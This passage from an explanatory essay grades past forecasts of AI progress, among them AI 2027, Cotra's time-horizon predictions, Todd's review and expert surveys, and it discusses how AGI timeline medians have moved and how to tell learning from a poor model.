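| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses, so part of the increase may come from dropping those predictions.

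Stretching the scenario's calendar turns the pace into a date. In the scenario, AI automates all coding around the start of 2027 (21 months after publication) and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year (33 months). At 65% of the scenario's pace, those stages take 32 and 51 months, which puts them in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 and mid-2030.

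This is a convenient way to update a forecast, but it assumes that the later stages will be delayed in the same proportion as the earlier ones. A company's revenue in 2025 provides almost no evidence about how fast superintelligence would follow automated coding.

The scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up fairly well. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and few people used them as personal assistants. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign that this has happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

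Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right. But he expected US limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both came in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected didn't happen. His record is a good reason to take his later forecasts seriously, though people tend to remember the scenarios that came true and forget the rest.

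### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) for a February model. This didn't contradict her forecast, but the horizon still had ten months to grow, and by early March she was guessing more than 100 hours.

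Her percentiles imply an 80% chance of a horizon above 15 hours, 50% above 24 and 20% above 40. A result between 15 and 40 hours would give an average Brier score of 0.11 on those three questions. A result above 40 hours would give 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% to all three. METR's March estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would grow to about 90 hours by December if it doubled every 3.6 months.

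It may not be possible to score the forecast precisely, because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Cotra also suspects that the time horizon starts to lose its meaning at several weeks of work, because people usually divide such projects into smaller tasks. A forecasting question about a fast-growing quantity needs a second measure in case the first stops working.

In October, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by taking what those leaders expected within six months and predicting that it would take six to 18 months.

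Some of the errors were very large. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 November and 20 December 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to Todd's figures, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

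| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (median AI researcher, December 2024) | about 2054 | 2026 |

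The Forecasting Research Institute collected the time-horizon forecasts in April and May 2026, when the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed.

Todd gives two reasons for his own missed forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read benchmark scores as if each percentage point represented the same amount of progress. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as going from 10% to 12%.

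Most of the forecasts in the review concern benchmarks and revenue, both of which grew quickly. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, and Todd says they were right.

Some critics of fast forecasts have also changed their minds. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 forum post, argued that METR's chart had too few points and didn't support forecasts of AGI before 2030. Reasoning that important new ideas take people between a month and the length of a PhD, the author read the chart as pointing to human-level AI between mid-2030 and 2040. The author also thought that progress had been slowing for two years and might stall. In 2026 the author added a note saying they seemed to have been wrong.

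The note doesn't explain which claim was wrong. In the comments, the author had said that novel insights from AI and METR's results holding up would be persuasive. Both have since happened. It is still too early to tell whether the range of dates for human-level AI is wrong.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, but hospitals still depend on them. Many executives expected fully driverless cars to be common long before now. Cruise, which tried to build them, no longer exists. One commenter on the critic's post blamed the delay on manufacturing and regulation more than on the technology, since US rules limited each manufacturer to 2,500 such vehicles a year.

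AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Besides Hinton's prediction, the misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

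This seems to contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But the most prominent predictions are probably among the boldest, and the ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, even if it comes true six months later. Five cases are also too few to establish how often such predictions fail.

Surveyed experts have also predicted some milestones too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded forecasts from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The median researcher expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by mid-2020, and it did so in 2021. The researchers also expected AI to handle phone banking as well as a person by 2022, which it hadn't done when the article appeared.

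Many of the predictions that expected change too soon were about jobs and products, while those that expected it too late were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. The same person could therefore have underestimated how quickly abilities would improve and overestimated how soon they would affect jobs and products.

### Which step each result tests

| Result | Step it tests |
|---|---|
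| Time horizon or benchmark score at the end of a year | Whether the trend continues |
| Success rate on a company's own research tasks | Whether the trend holds for real work |
| Revenue of AI companies | Whether customers find AI worth paying for |
| Scores on unfamiliar kinds of task that companies haven't trained for | Whether the ability stands for general intelligence |
| Pace of progress once AI does most of the research | Whether the later stages follow, and how fast |

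Most of the successful predictions so far belong in the first and third rows. They support the trend, but they barely test the step from one ability to general intelligence, and they don't test whether the later stages exist.

Two people might both give an 80% chance that the time horizon will pass 40 hours, even though one thinks the same progress will spread to all cognitive work and the other thinks it will stay confined to tasks that a program can check. If the horizon passes 40 hours, both get a Brier score of 0.04, and a listener who was undecided between their views should remain so. A question about an event to which the first person gave 80% and the second gave 20% would be far more useful. If the event happened, the undecided listener should become 80% confident in the first person's view.

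Revenue has the same weakness, because a company could earn a lot from an AI that was good only at programming. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 is more relevant to the later stages, and the AI Futures Model had given it less than a 4% chance.

### How the medians have moved

| Forecasters and event | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
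| AI researchers, full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026); November 2030 in another 2026 listing |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | | 2050 (spring 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 (before April 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | early 2032 (before April 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) |

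The rows use different definitions, so only changes within a row are informative. Those changes can still mislead. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* points out that an aggregate forecast can move because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 past predictions, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the prediction. Experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. The data were limited, but recent surveys show the same pattern. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI 24 years ahead, as did the experts surveyed in 2026 for AGI. The Metaculus median is an exception, having fallen from about 50 years ahead to less than ten.

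News reports can make a revision look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. The most likely year is usually earlier than the median because a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone might think 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI and still give it only a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. Some newspapers also presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's, because the group's website showed Lifland's by default.

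### Learning or a poor model

A forecaster who never revises is ignoring evidence, but if the forecast date moves by years every few months, the model behind it may not be able to predict much. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, he and his colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That can't come before an Automated Coder, so his date for the Automated Coder had moved at least two years earlier in three months.

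Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and thinks next year's results are equally likely to raise it to 70% or lower it to 30%. The average is 50%, so the forecast is consistent. But if they are sure the results will raise it to 70%, they should already be saying 70%.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares successive forecasts by well-known researchers and Metaculus. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Moving together may be reasonable, because the same surprising results should shift everyone's forecast in the same direction. But the article's author admits to being fairly sure which way the next revision will go, which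 is a reason to revise now.

A revised forecast can reflect learning or a poor model, and knowing what caused the revision helps to tell which. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, the doubling time was shortened in response to data, while Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder because his judgement had changed. Bug fixes moved the group's 2025 forecast by months because the original had been wrong, not because anything in the world had changed.

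A wrong date doesn't always mean the whole model was bad. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the most speculative parts of Cotra's 2020 forecast held up well, including its use of effective compute to measure progress. Sarma and colleagues note that algorithms improved faster than the forecast assumed. Correcting one input like this is much less worrying than adding a new part to the model after every surprise.

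The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecaster who underestimates the pace of progress every time has made each revision too small. Todd says that he corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, as they should be if he had learned from his errors. Forecasters can check whether a revision improved accuracy by keeping the old model, testing it and the revised one on the same new questions, and comparing their scores.
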